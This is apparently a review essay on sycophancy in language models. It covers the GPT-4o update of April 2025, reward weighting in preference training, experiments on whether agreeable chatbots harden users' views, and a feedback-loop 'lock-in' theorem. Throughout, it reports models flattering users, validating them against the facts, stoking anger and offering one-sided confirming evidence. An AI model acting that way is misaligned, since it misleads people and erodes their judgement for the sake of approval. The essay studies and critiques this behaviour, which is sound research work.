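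Sycophancy also built up within conversations. A more sycophantic message from the user predicted a slightly more sycophantic reply, which in turn predicted slightly more sycophancy in the user's next message. When the researchers replaced the people with GPT-4o simulating them, the models responded to a sycophantic user by becoming less sycophantic. A developer who tests or trains a chatbot on simulated users, as many multi-turn projects do, could therefore miss the escalation.

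### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company saw over the weekend that something was wrong, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

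OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The company believes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings added in this update, together with its other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changing the weight of one reward signal can reverse a model's usual answer. Suppose the main signal scores an answer that agrees with Joan 0.3 points below one that questions her, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.4 points above. If the thumbs signal counts for half, agreeing scores 0.1 points lower overall, and with $\beta = 0.1$ a model that initially agreed half the time ends up agreeing 27 per cent of the time. If the thumbs signal counts in full, agreeing scores 0.1 points higher and the model agrees 73 per cent of the time, even though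 no user's taste has changed. OpenAI did not disclose the real weights, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment. The update also used fresher data, and each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI sided with the users and released it. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, partly because of user feedback. People can evidently approve of an agreeable model in a short trial but object once they have seen more of it, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings mainly record the first reaction.

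OpenAI promised to change its training and the model's system prompt to discourage sycophancy. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat it as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials went well. Whether these measures worked has to be judged from later models.

### Whether users want more agreement than they get

If approval always rose with agreement, commercial pressure would push chatbots towards ever more flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how agreement affects approval using four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their standing instructions. The objective version was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its ground unless the user offered new evidence. The softly sycophantic version was told to support the user and criticise gently, the strongly sycophantic version was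 told to agree even against the facts, and the baseline version was given no such instructions.

In the first test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed each of the four versions to give wrong answers to factual questions. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time, the baseline 59.6 per cent, the softly sycophantic version 44.7 per cent and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7 per cent. On neutral questions without pressure, all four were about equally accurate.

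Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, they gave the objective version, which was less agreeable than the baseline, average ratings of 3.66 for respect, 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust. The baseline scored 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of the three measures. In a separate study, 198 people used the versions for feedback on their emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

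Naveed and Fain caution that participants did not choose falsehoods over truths, since the accuracy test used different questions that they never saw. The instructions also changed tone along with agreement, so participants may have rated the objective version lower because it was curt. If so, a developer could fix the problem by teaching models to disagree more graciously. But if people dislike the disagreement itself, the problem lies in the preferences that training is meant to serve. One result fits this second explanation. People's confidence in their own opinion fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective version and in 3.6 per cent of those with the baseline, though the evidence for a difference across the four versions was borderline after correction for multiple tests. Losing confidence in an opinion is unpleasant even when the disagreement is polite, but it is also how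 people revise their views.

### Sycophancy in current models

The baseline in that study also serves as an independent test of a 2026 model's default behaviour. When users stated a view and then asked a question with two possible answers, GPT-5.4-mini gave the answer that matched their view between 72 and 80 per cent of the time, depending on the subject. A neutral model would do so 50 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4-mini also affirmed the user in 78 per cent of its replies to personal questions and statements of opinion, and accepted the user's framing without question in half of them. Some of that affirmation was surely deserved, but the figures don't show how much.

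A test with 1,591 pairs of messages avoids this difficulty. The two messages in each pair described the same conflict from opposite sides, and in 25 per cent of the pairs GPT-5.4-mini told both parties that they were not in the wrong. The objective instructions reduced this only to 19 per cent, although they reduced the rate of affirmation from 78 to 50 per cent. Telling a model to be less sycophantic apparently changes its manner more easily than its verdicts. GPT-5.4-mini is not OpenAI's most capable model, and these rates may not hold for larger ones.

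Developers increasingly let an AI model, rather than people, judge answers by written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant criteria could teach sycophancy by themselves. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, and trained a small Llama model against criteria that either emphasised or played down each value. After 1,000 training steps, the criteria that emphasised these values had produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than those that played them down. With values picked at random, emphasis sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Replacing human raters with AI judges therefore doesn't remove the problem, though on this evidence the effect is modest even with values chosen to produce it.

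Information about the user made more difference. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even when that person was not the user, while a long stretch of analytical text lowered it slightly. A chatbot that stores information about a user may therefore be more likely to agree with her when she is wrong than the same model is in a test without that information.

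## What agreeing answers do to people's views

In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported on six projects, with more than 11,000 participants in all, that tested experimentally whether agreeable chatbots make people less likely to revise their views. In most of the experiments, people were surer of themselves after talking to an agreeing chatbot than after talking to a disagreeing one. Entrenchment depends on whether they were also surer than they would have been with a neutral chatbot or none at all, and the results on that conflict.

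### How much more often models side with the user

The best-known of these projects is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which first measured how often 11 models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. It reported that the models did so 49 per cent more often than people, but that figure is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. In the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people answering requests for advice affirmed the asker 39 per cent of the time. The models did so between 77 and 94 per cent of the time, or about 87 per cent on average. The gap is 48 points, which means the models affirmed the asker more than twice as often as people did.

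The headline figure of 49 appears to be an average over three test sets. The first was the requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts on which the community had ruled against the poster, and the models cleared the poster 51 per cent of the time. The third contained about 6,500 statements describing lies, forged signatures, self-harm and other harmful acts. The models affirmed 47 per cent of these, and there were no human answers for comparison.

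The advice figures leave out most of the answers, because most neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action. When all answers are counted, people clearly endorsed the user in 12 per cent of cases and the models in 11 to 40 per cent. Most models still endorsed users more often than people did, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which answers are counted. On the Reddit posts, the models had to choose between two verdicts, so choosing at random would also have cleared half the posters. When the researchers let the models answer freely, they cleared 56 per cent of the posters.

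### Whether people think they were in the right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from the Reddit forum. In one quarrel, a man told his family at Christmas in his brother's home that his wife was six weeks pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that said either that they were in the wrong or that they were not. In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it over eight turns with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to regard the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

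Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table shows the difference in average ratings between the agreeing and disapproving replies.

| Experiment | People | Conviction of being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
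| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed a conflict of their own, perhaps because they already had an opinion about it. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author significantly affected these ratings, although participants trusted the reply more when they thought a person had written it. When participants in the imagined quarrels wrote to the other person, half of those who had read an agreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest. In the live chats, people rated the agreeing model's answers 9 per cent higher for quality and said they were more likely to use it again.

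The effect may arise partly because the agreeing model mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than one in ten replies in the transcripts, much less often than the disapproving model did. Leaving out that point of view can entrench the user's own, as it would if Joan's chatbot never mentioned her friend's dying mother.

But the experiments can't show whether the agreeing model raised people's conviction or the disapproving model lowered it. In the live chats, conviction averaged about 5.2 with the agreeing model and 4.2 with the disapproving one. Without any chat, the average might have been 4.2, which would mean agreement accounts for the whole difference, or 5.2, which would mean it accounts for none. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. A lower score also isn't necessarily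 an improvement, because the disapproving model had instructions to find fault whatever the person described, and the researchers had deliberately asked for conflicts in which either side might be right.

A later study of conflict scenarios, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, 2026), did include a neutral chatbot and had 1,099 participants. After one conversation, those who had talked to the agreeing chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and they considered the other person's perspective just as much. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as thinking oneself right, so both results can be true. Still, the disapproving model probably accounts for much of the one-point gap in the live chats.

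### Whether political opinions harden

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people to test whether agreeing chatbots affect opinions that people already hold strongly. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first. Participants rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, chatted briefly with GPT-4o, and then gave the same ratings again. One group talked to a version instructed to validate their perspective, another to a version instructed to question it, and a third to GPT-4o without such instructions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and healthcare as topics.

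Because this design includes a control group and ratings from before the chat, it can test separately whether agreement hardens people's views and whether disagreement softens them, which the experiments on quarrels could not do. Rathje and colleagues found that chatbots that validated people made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed made them less so. Participants also thought the validating chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased. After talking to a validating chatbot, they were more likely to rate themselves above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

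The results for the chatbot without special instructions matter most for RLHF, because they show the effect of the model as its developer trained it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, summarise the work as showing that standard models had no effect on political attitudes, while versions instructed to agree or disagree sometimes shifted them. On these topics, then, views hardened because of the researchers' instructions. Ordinary training may make models agree with users less about gun control than about a quarrel with a friend, since developers have good reason to keep their products from taking sides in politics.

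In the third experiment, some agreeing chatbots gave facts supporting the participant's side, while others only offered validation. The one-sided facts were the main reason participants' views became more extreme and certain, and the validation was the main reason they enjoyed the conversation. If the same holds in everyday use, a developer could reduce the hardening of opinions by presenting both sides, while keeping much of the warmth that earns a thumbs-up. The hardening can still count as entrenchment even if every fact was true, because the selection was one-sided.

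People can become more extreme in their views without becoming entrenched. A person who moves from mild to strong support for gun control has changed her mind, and might change it again as easily. Certainty is closer to entrenchment, but the best test is how people respond to the next person who disagrees with them. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which people talked to a chatbot and then discussed the subject with another person. Those who had talked to an opposing chatbot shifted their opinions more than those who had talked to a reinforcing one, although they trusted the chatbot less. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so again we can't tell whether reinforcement made opinions harder to change or opposition made them easier to change. Participants from the reinforcing group also expressed more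 agreement with their human partners than the others did, which would be surprising if their views had become entrenched.

### How confirming examples can mislead a rational learner

People might become more certain of a view after a chatbot agrees with them because they enjoy hearing that they are right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that a learner who takes no pleasure in agreement can also become more certain. The explanation depends on how the chatbot chooses its examples and how the learner thinks it chooses them.

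One experiment used a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and guess the rule behind them. The rule in this version was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. An agreeable chatbot can offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule.

Suppose a learner is considering only two rules. The narrow one is three consecutive even numbers in ascending order, and the broad one, which is correct, is any three even numbers. With numbers up to 20, and allowing repeats, 8 sequences fit the narrow rule and 1,000 fit the broad one. After seeing 2-4-6, she thinks the narrow rule is 60 per cent likely and says so. The chatbot answers with 8-10-12. If she assumes that it picked this sequence at random from all those that fit the hidden rule, Bayes' rule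 tells her to update her odds as follows, where $d$ is the new sequence:

$$\frac{P(\text{narrow} \mid d)}{P(\text{broad} \mid d)} = \frac{P(\text{narrow})}{P(\text{broad})} \times \frac{P(d \mid \text{narrow})}{P(d \mid \text{broad})} = \frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{1/8}{1/1000} = 187.5$$

She is now 99.5 per cent sure of the wrong rule. Her calculation is correct, but she wrongly assumed that the chatbot picked at random from sequences that fit the true rule. It picked 8-10-12 to fit her guess, and would have done so whichever rule was true. If she had known this, she would have stayed 60 per cent sure. A random pick would have exposed her mistake 992 times in 1,000, since a sequence such as 14-2-8 rules out the narrow rule.

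Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Let $d_0$ be the evidence that people start with, and suppose each person puts forward a hypothesis $h$ with the same probability that they assign to it. The chatbot then produces an example $d_1$ from whichever hypothesis the person named. Averaged over everyone, belief in each hypothesis does not move:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

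Of a thousand learners in the example, 600 name the narrow rule and 400 the broad one. The 600 all become 99.5 per cent sure of the narrow rule. Of the 400, about 397 see a sequence that rules it out and become certain of the broad rule. The other three see a sequence that fits both rules and wrongly switch to the narrow one. Almost everyone is now nearly certain, but the average belief in the narrow rule is still 60 per cent, and the group is no closer to the truth.

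Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people to try the puzzle with GPT-5.1 over three rounds. In each round, participants stated a rule and rated how likely it was to be correct. The table shows how many had found the correct rule by the end.

| What the chatbot did | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Gave sequences that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% |
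| Praised the participant, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Gave sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no instructions about praise or sequences | 5.9% |

People using the model without special instructions did as badly as those using the one told to confirm their guesses, and their confidence rose by a similar amount. The model told to praise people did not lower the discovery rate any further, which fits the political finding that selective evidence affects beliefs more than compliments do. Contrary to prediction, the difference between confirming and contradicting people's guesses could easily have arisen by chance. About 16 per cent of the random-sequence group dropped out, more than in the other groups, but its success rate would still be roughly a quarter if all of them had failed.

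The experiment shows that a standard model can leave people confident and wrong, but it doesn't show that preference training is the reason. A model that had only learned to predict text might also continue 2-4-6 with 8-10-12. The comparison is also demanding, because random examples of the true rule are close to ideal teaching. People working alone might have made up their own confirming examples, as Wason's original participants tended to, and done no better than those using the standard model. Participants also had little invested in the guess they had just made about three numbers.

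### Choices made with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann compared chatting with a model to not chatting, and their result is the hardest to reconcile with entrenchment. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing in a portfolio, forecasting the stock market and supporting a public policy. Before each decision, people said which way they were leaning. Some then decided straight away, while others first chatted with either a standard model or one instructed to be more agreeable.

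The researchers measured polarisation, which they defined as the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. Suppose that, without a chat, people who lean towards generosity give a stranger $6 on average and those who lean the other way give $2. If the averages after a chat are $5.50 and $2.50, the gap has shrunk from $4 to $3, so the chat has reduced polarisation. If the chatbot had pushed both groups further in the direction they already leaned, the gap would have grown.

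The standard model was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and it gave 63 per cent more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet chatting with it reduced polarisation by 0.22 standard deviations. Polarisation fell by a statistically significant amount in ten of the 30 tasks and rose by one in only a single task. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected polarisation to increase.

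The more agreeable version was 59 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the user's view. It reduced polarisation less than the standard model did, so agreement pulled people towards their initial leanings, but it didn't leave them further apart than people who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that a sycophantic answer can still contain enough neglected considerations and useful facts to outweigh its slant. Consistent with this, chatting with the standard model improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer.

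The standard model also made people more confident that they had chosen well, by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer and by 0.12 on tasks that depended on their own preferences. The added confidence came with better answers on the tasks with a correct answer, but nobody can say whether it was justified on the preference tasks. People may have left the chat with a somewhat different choice and held it more firmly, which would weaken their original view and perhaps entrench the new one.

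A narrower gap is not always an improvement. If a chatbot gives everyone similar advice, their choices will converge whether or not the advice suits them. That would be a small case of the loss of diversity that Qiu and colleagues treat as a sign of lock-in. The improvement in accuracy suggests that similar advice isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how much of her money a person should give to a stranger.

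The explanation also implies that the result may not carry over to Joan. A chatbot can give an investor new facts about shares, and those facts may count against her hunch. Its only information about Joan's friend is what Joan typed while she was angry. It could still remind her of something she mentioned and overlooked, but it has much less information to offset its agreement. Another reason the result may not carry over is that the leanings in the experiment were only minutes old.

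### Three weeks with an agreeing chatbot

Joan would probably talk to a chatbot many times, and small effects could build up. Ibrahim and colleagues studied repeated use in a three-week trial with 1,364 people. They randomly assigned each participant an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot talked to it every other day about topics such as relationships, careers and personal habits. The neutral chatbot offered several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging one questioned the user's views and gave counterarguments. All three chatbots had the same instructions on tone.

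People who used the agreeing chatbot felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who used the neutral one. Across the chatbot groups, certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. The agreeing chatbot also had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, a person's readiness to accept that they might be wrong. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 340 people, so the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation. Still, the results count against the idea that a few weeks of agreement make people dramatically more certain.

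By the end, people with the agreeing chatbot were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 points compared with 5.70, although they spent no less time with other people. They reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice and felt increasingly understood by it, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

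Agreeing answers could entrench views indirectly, by making people less inclined to seek other opinions. In a separate experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues had participants discuss a personal problem with an agreeing or neutral chatbot and then imagine raising it with someone close to them. After the agreeing chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make themselves understood, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. The second difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Someone who feels this way may not ring a sister who would have told them to wait. Their view would then go unchallenged even if the chatbot had not made them more certain of it, and asking how certain they felt would not reveal this effect. However, Ibrahim and colleagues asked only what people expected of such a conversation, and did not observe whether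 they went on to have it.

People also tend to choose agreement when they can. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the agreeing one. They were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objectivity. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, however, participants rated the extra-agreeable version as less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. People may like agreement up to roughly the level current models already provide.

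### What the experiments compared

The experiments differ in ways that affect how much each one can say about RLHF and about entrenchment.

| Experiment | Where the agreement came from | What people reported | When | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Written replies and prompts | Judgement of their own conduct, intention to make amends | Right after | Disapproving replies |
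| Rathje and colleagues | Prompts, plus a standard model | Political attitude and certainty | Before and right after | Disagreeing chatbot, chat about pets |
| Batista and Griffiths | Prompts, plus a standard model | Belief about a rule and confidence in it | During three rounds | Random or contradicting examples |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | A standard model, plus a prompted version | Choice and confidence | Leaning before, choice right after | No chat |
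| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week trial | Prompts | Certainty, humility, where they would seek advice | Throughout three weeks | Neutral chatbot |

Most of the agreement came from instructions that researchers wrote, and how it compares in strength with real products varies. Cheng and colleagues gave the earlier turns of their participants' conversations to standard versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, which endorsed the user about as often as the agreeing chatbot had, so the level of agreement in the experiment was realistic for personal conflicts. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their chatbots with 54 other models and found that the standard one was typical, while the extra-agreeable one was far more agreeable than anything on the market.

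Only some of these outcomes are preferences in the sense that matters for RLHF. Decisions about giving or risk come closest, since they depend on what a person wants. A guess about a number rule is a belief with a correct answer. Certainty can change even when what someone believes or wants stays the same. Joan's wish to end the friendship combines a belief about how her friend behaved with a preference about how to respond, and an experiment could find an effect on beliefs but miss one on preferences, or the reverse.

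### Links that remain untested

A complete case for entrenchment would show that preference-based fine-tuning makes models more agreeable, that more agreeable models make users surer of their views, and that this makes users less likely to revise those views later. Research on reward models and fine-tuning supports the first step for some models and some kinds of question. Experiments on people support the second step when researchers instruct a chatbot to agree and compare it with one that disagrees. The evidence for standard models is mixed. People who used them grew more confident in wrong guesses about a number rule, but people also moved away from their initial leanings in a wide range of decisions.

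None of these experiments gave some people a preference-trained model and others the same model without that training, so none isolates the effect of preference training. Kirk and colleagues compared Llama before and after fine-tuning on people's ratings, but they measured how people rated the models, not whether their opinions changed.

Whether this confidence makes people less likely to revise their views later has also not been tested. Someone may leave a conversation very sure of herself and reconsider the next morning. Even the three-week trial followed people while they were still using the chatbots, and it measured their certainty, not whether they had changed their minds on a particular problem. Its participants also brought different topics, so it is hard to judge whether any one of them should have reconsidered.

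A direct test would ask people for their view on a personal or political question, randomly assign them to one of the two models or to no chatbot, and return months later with a good objection they had not yet heard. If fewer people in the preference-trained chatbot group then revised their views, and the reasons the chatbot had given them did not explain the difference, that would be evidence of entrenchment. Such an experiment is affordable if the effect is large. Researchers would need about 150 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in revisions from 40 people in a hundred to 25, at the usual significance level. They would need about 4,100 per group to detect a fall from 40 to 37. An effect that small could still matter across hundreds of millions of users, and researchers would probably not have detected it in any of the experiments described here.

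## What happens when models are retrained on views they have influenced

After a month of agreeable conversations, Joan may be surer that her friend behaved selfishly. She then chooses between another pair of answers, or writes a post about loyalty that ends up in a web text dataset. If the developer trains the next model on her choice or her post, that model learns partly from its predecessor's influence on her. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a similar cycle for language in general, in which people absorb the narrow range of ideas in model-written text and repeat them in public discussion. Qiu and colleagues hypothesise that this feedback loop will eventually lead whole populations to false beliefs that later evidence can hardly shift. They support this lock-in hypothesis with a theorem, a simulation and an analysis of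 real conversations, of which the theorem gives the strongest support and the conversations the weakest.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a gardener tries a slug remedy once, thinks it worked and tells a chatbot. The developer trains the next version on conversations like his, and a year later that version recommends the remedy when he asks about slugs. He takes this as a second piece of evidence, although it is partly based on his own report. He grows more confident and says so in his next conversation, which the developer also trains on. Understandably but mistakenly, users tend to see a chatbot as an objective third party, and developers tend to treat preference data as if the model had not influenced it.

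Qiu and colleagues represent this with $N$ participants, one of them an AI, who all try to estimate an unknown number $\mu$. In each round everyone takes a measurement with some random error. Participant $i$ has a private estimate $\hat\mu_i$, which is the average of her own measurements so far. Its precision $p_i$, the confidence it deserves, grows in proportion to the number of measurements. She also has an overall belief $\hat\nu_i$, with precision $q_i$, which combines her private estimate with the overall beliefs of the participants she listens to:

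$$q_{i,t+1} = p_{i,t+1} + \sum_j w_{ij}\, q_{j,t} \qquad\qquad \hat\nu_{i,t+1} = \frac{p_{i,t+1}\,\hat\mu_{i,t+1} + \sum_j w_{ij}\, q_{j,t}\,\hat\nu_{j,t}}{q_{i,t+1}}$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is the trust that $i$ places in $j$. At 1, she takes $j$'s stated confidence at face value. At 0.5 she halves it, and at 0 she ignores $j$. Together the weights form a trust matrix, in which the AI has the first row and column. With three people who don't talk to each other, it looks like this, and each further person adds another $\lambda_1$ to the first row and another $\lambda_2$ to the first column:

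$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \lambda_1 & \lambda_1 & \lambda_1 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $\lambda_1$ is the weight that training gives to each person's belief, and $\lambda_2$ is the weight that each person gives to the AI's belief. The double counting happens because nobody subtracts what the AI has already learned from them.

Suppose the AI's belief gains one unit of confidence. Each of the $N-1$ people then adds $\lambda_2$ units to her own, and the next round of training returns $\lambda_1$ times that amount from each of them. The AI's belief has now gained another $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ units without any new evidence. If that product is below 1, the echo fades. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially, while real measurements arrive at a steady rate. Qiu and colleagues state that the participants reach the truth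 if the product is at most 1, and that they are certain not to reach it if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The table shows the results of their equations for 100 people and one AI after 20 rounds. It expresses a person's confidence as the number of measurements that would justify it.

| Both weights | $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ | Measurements she has made | Measurements that would justify her confidence |
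|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 20 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 120 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 20 | about 1,050,000 |

The 101 participants have made only 2,020 measurements in total. The group is exactly at the threshold when the weights are 0.1. When they are 0.2, each participant is hundreds of times more confident than all 2,020 measurements could justify, so a participant's next measurement counts for less than one part in two million.

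In the theorem as printed, the private estimate $\hat\mu_i$ fails to reach the truth. This seems to be a slip, because that estimate is an average of independent measurements and so converges on the truth whatever anybody else believes. The proof in the appendix defines the error as the distance between the overall belief $\hat\nu_i$ and the truth, so the theorem must be about the overall belief. Read that way, it describes people whose own experience would eventually correct them if they gave it any weight.

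The theorem also doesn't specify how wrong the group is. With weights of 0.2, each round's measurements count on average about half as much as the previous round's, so the first few rounds largely determine the result. But the early errors of a hundred people mostly cancel out. If a single measurement is typically off by 10 points, the equations leave the group stuck less than one point from the truth. That error is small, though pooling all their measurements properly would have reduced it to 0.2 points. A large error would require something the model leaves out, such as early measurements that all err in the same direction.

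### Whether real users are above the threshold

With a million users, weights of just over one in a thousand would be enough to cross the threshold. But trust usually shrinks as a crowd grows, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge with the example of a reader who is moved less by a poll of five million people than by a conversation with five friends. Training dilutes each person's contribution similarly. If the weights on all users add up to 1 however many users there are, then $(N-1)\lambda_1 = 1$, and the group crosses the threshold only if $\lambda_2$ is above 1, meaning people trust the AI more than themselves. Some people do trust it that much on subjects such as the side effects of a drug, but fewer would when deciding whether to forgive a friend.

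An extension of the theorem allows trust to vary between people and change slowly, as long as the combined product stays above 1. Qiu and colleagues mention forces that the model omits, including fact-checking and AI abilities that don't derive from human opinion, but leave open how strongly these would pull people back.

Preferences fit the model less well than beliefs do. In the model, participants try to find a number that exists independently of them, and there may be no such number for how much loyalty an old friend deserves. Double counting could still make people too confident about such a question, because they would mistake their own view for independent agreement. That would be entrenchment, but the theorem couldn't show that their answer was wrong.

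### A simulated population

To test whether opinions in ordinary language would behave like the numbers, Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play people with short written opinions. Another copy played an authority. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They were whether a shrinking population is good for future generations, whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis, the quality of public debate since Donald Trump's first election, and the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling.

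In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and then revised their opinions. They had instructions to treat it as an expert, although it based its answers on a list of their own opinions. A larger model scored each opinion from 0 to 1, with two opposed positions at the ends of the scale. Over 200 rounds, opinions on each of the four topics converged near 0.1 or 0.9, and the result held across eight runs. On Ginsburg, the population started as two camps with an average of about 0.5 and finished near 0.9.

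The instructions may explain much of this. The simulated people were told to state their opinion in fewer than ten words, take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex, which makes it hard to stay in the middle. The ends of the scale are also less extreme than they sound. One of the two positions on Ginsburg was that staying was a personal choice that doesn't diminish her legacy, which many moderate people believe. And because the same language model played both the people and the authority, any leaning it had on Ginsburg could have pulled everyone the same way without a feedback loop. The authority could see the group's opinions in all the runs that Qiu and colleagues describe, so no comparison separates the effect of a feedback loop from that of the model's own leaning. They also didn't retrain any model between rounds.

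An earlier design, which the researchers report in an appendix, shows that a simulation can produce lock-in merely because of how it is set up. Simulated users consulted a tutor and added what they had learned to a shared list of statements, which the tutor read before its next lesson. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the whole list: research integrity in one and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. But the list could hold only 100 statements, and the lowest-ranked ones dropped off. When the researchers removed this limit, the lock-in disappeared, so they abandoned the design.

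### Looking for the loop in ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through an independent website over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use, then used a language model to extract more than five million concepts from the rest. They arranged these concepts in a tree, with narrow groups of related concepts inside broader ones, and concentrated on the 2.5 per cent most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

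Their main measure of diversity takes two concepts at random from users' messages, finds the smallest group in the tree that contains both, and asks how large that group is compared with the whole tree:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\mathcal{T}|\,/\,|\mathcal{T}_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |\mathcal{T}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of concepts in the tree and $|\mathcal{T}_{uv}|$ the number in the smallest group containing concepts $u$ and $v$. If the tree has a million concepts and the smallest shared group always has a thousand, diversity is 0.5. It is 1 if the concepts have nothing in common and 0 if they are all the same.

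If the loop were narrowing people's ideas, diversity should have fallen over the year. The diversity of moral, political and religious concepts did fall in conversations with GPT-4, but it rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, though they doubt that this explains the difference for value-laden concepts. They also suggest that people may have been finding more varied uses for chatbots, which would counteract any narrowing.

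A slow trend can have many causes, so the researchers also used a regression kink design, which looks for a sudden change in a trend's slope. Suppose diversity has been falling by 0.001 a week, and starts falling by 0.003 a week on the day the website switches to a new version of the model. Changes in who visits the site or what people are curious about usually build up gradually, so a bend on that day is a reason to suspect the switch. The researchers fitted one curve to the data before each switch and another to the data after it, then tested whether the slopes differed where the curves met. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches they had data for, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5-turbo. For the most recent GPT-3.5-turbo switch, other measures gave weaker results, and one pointed the other way.

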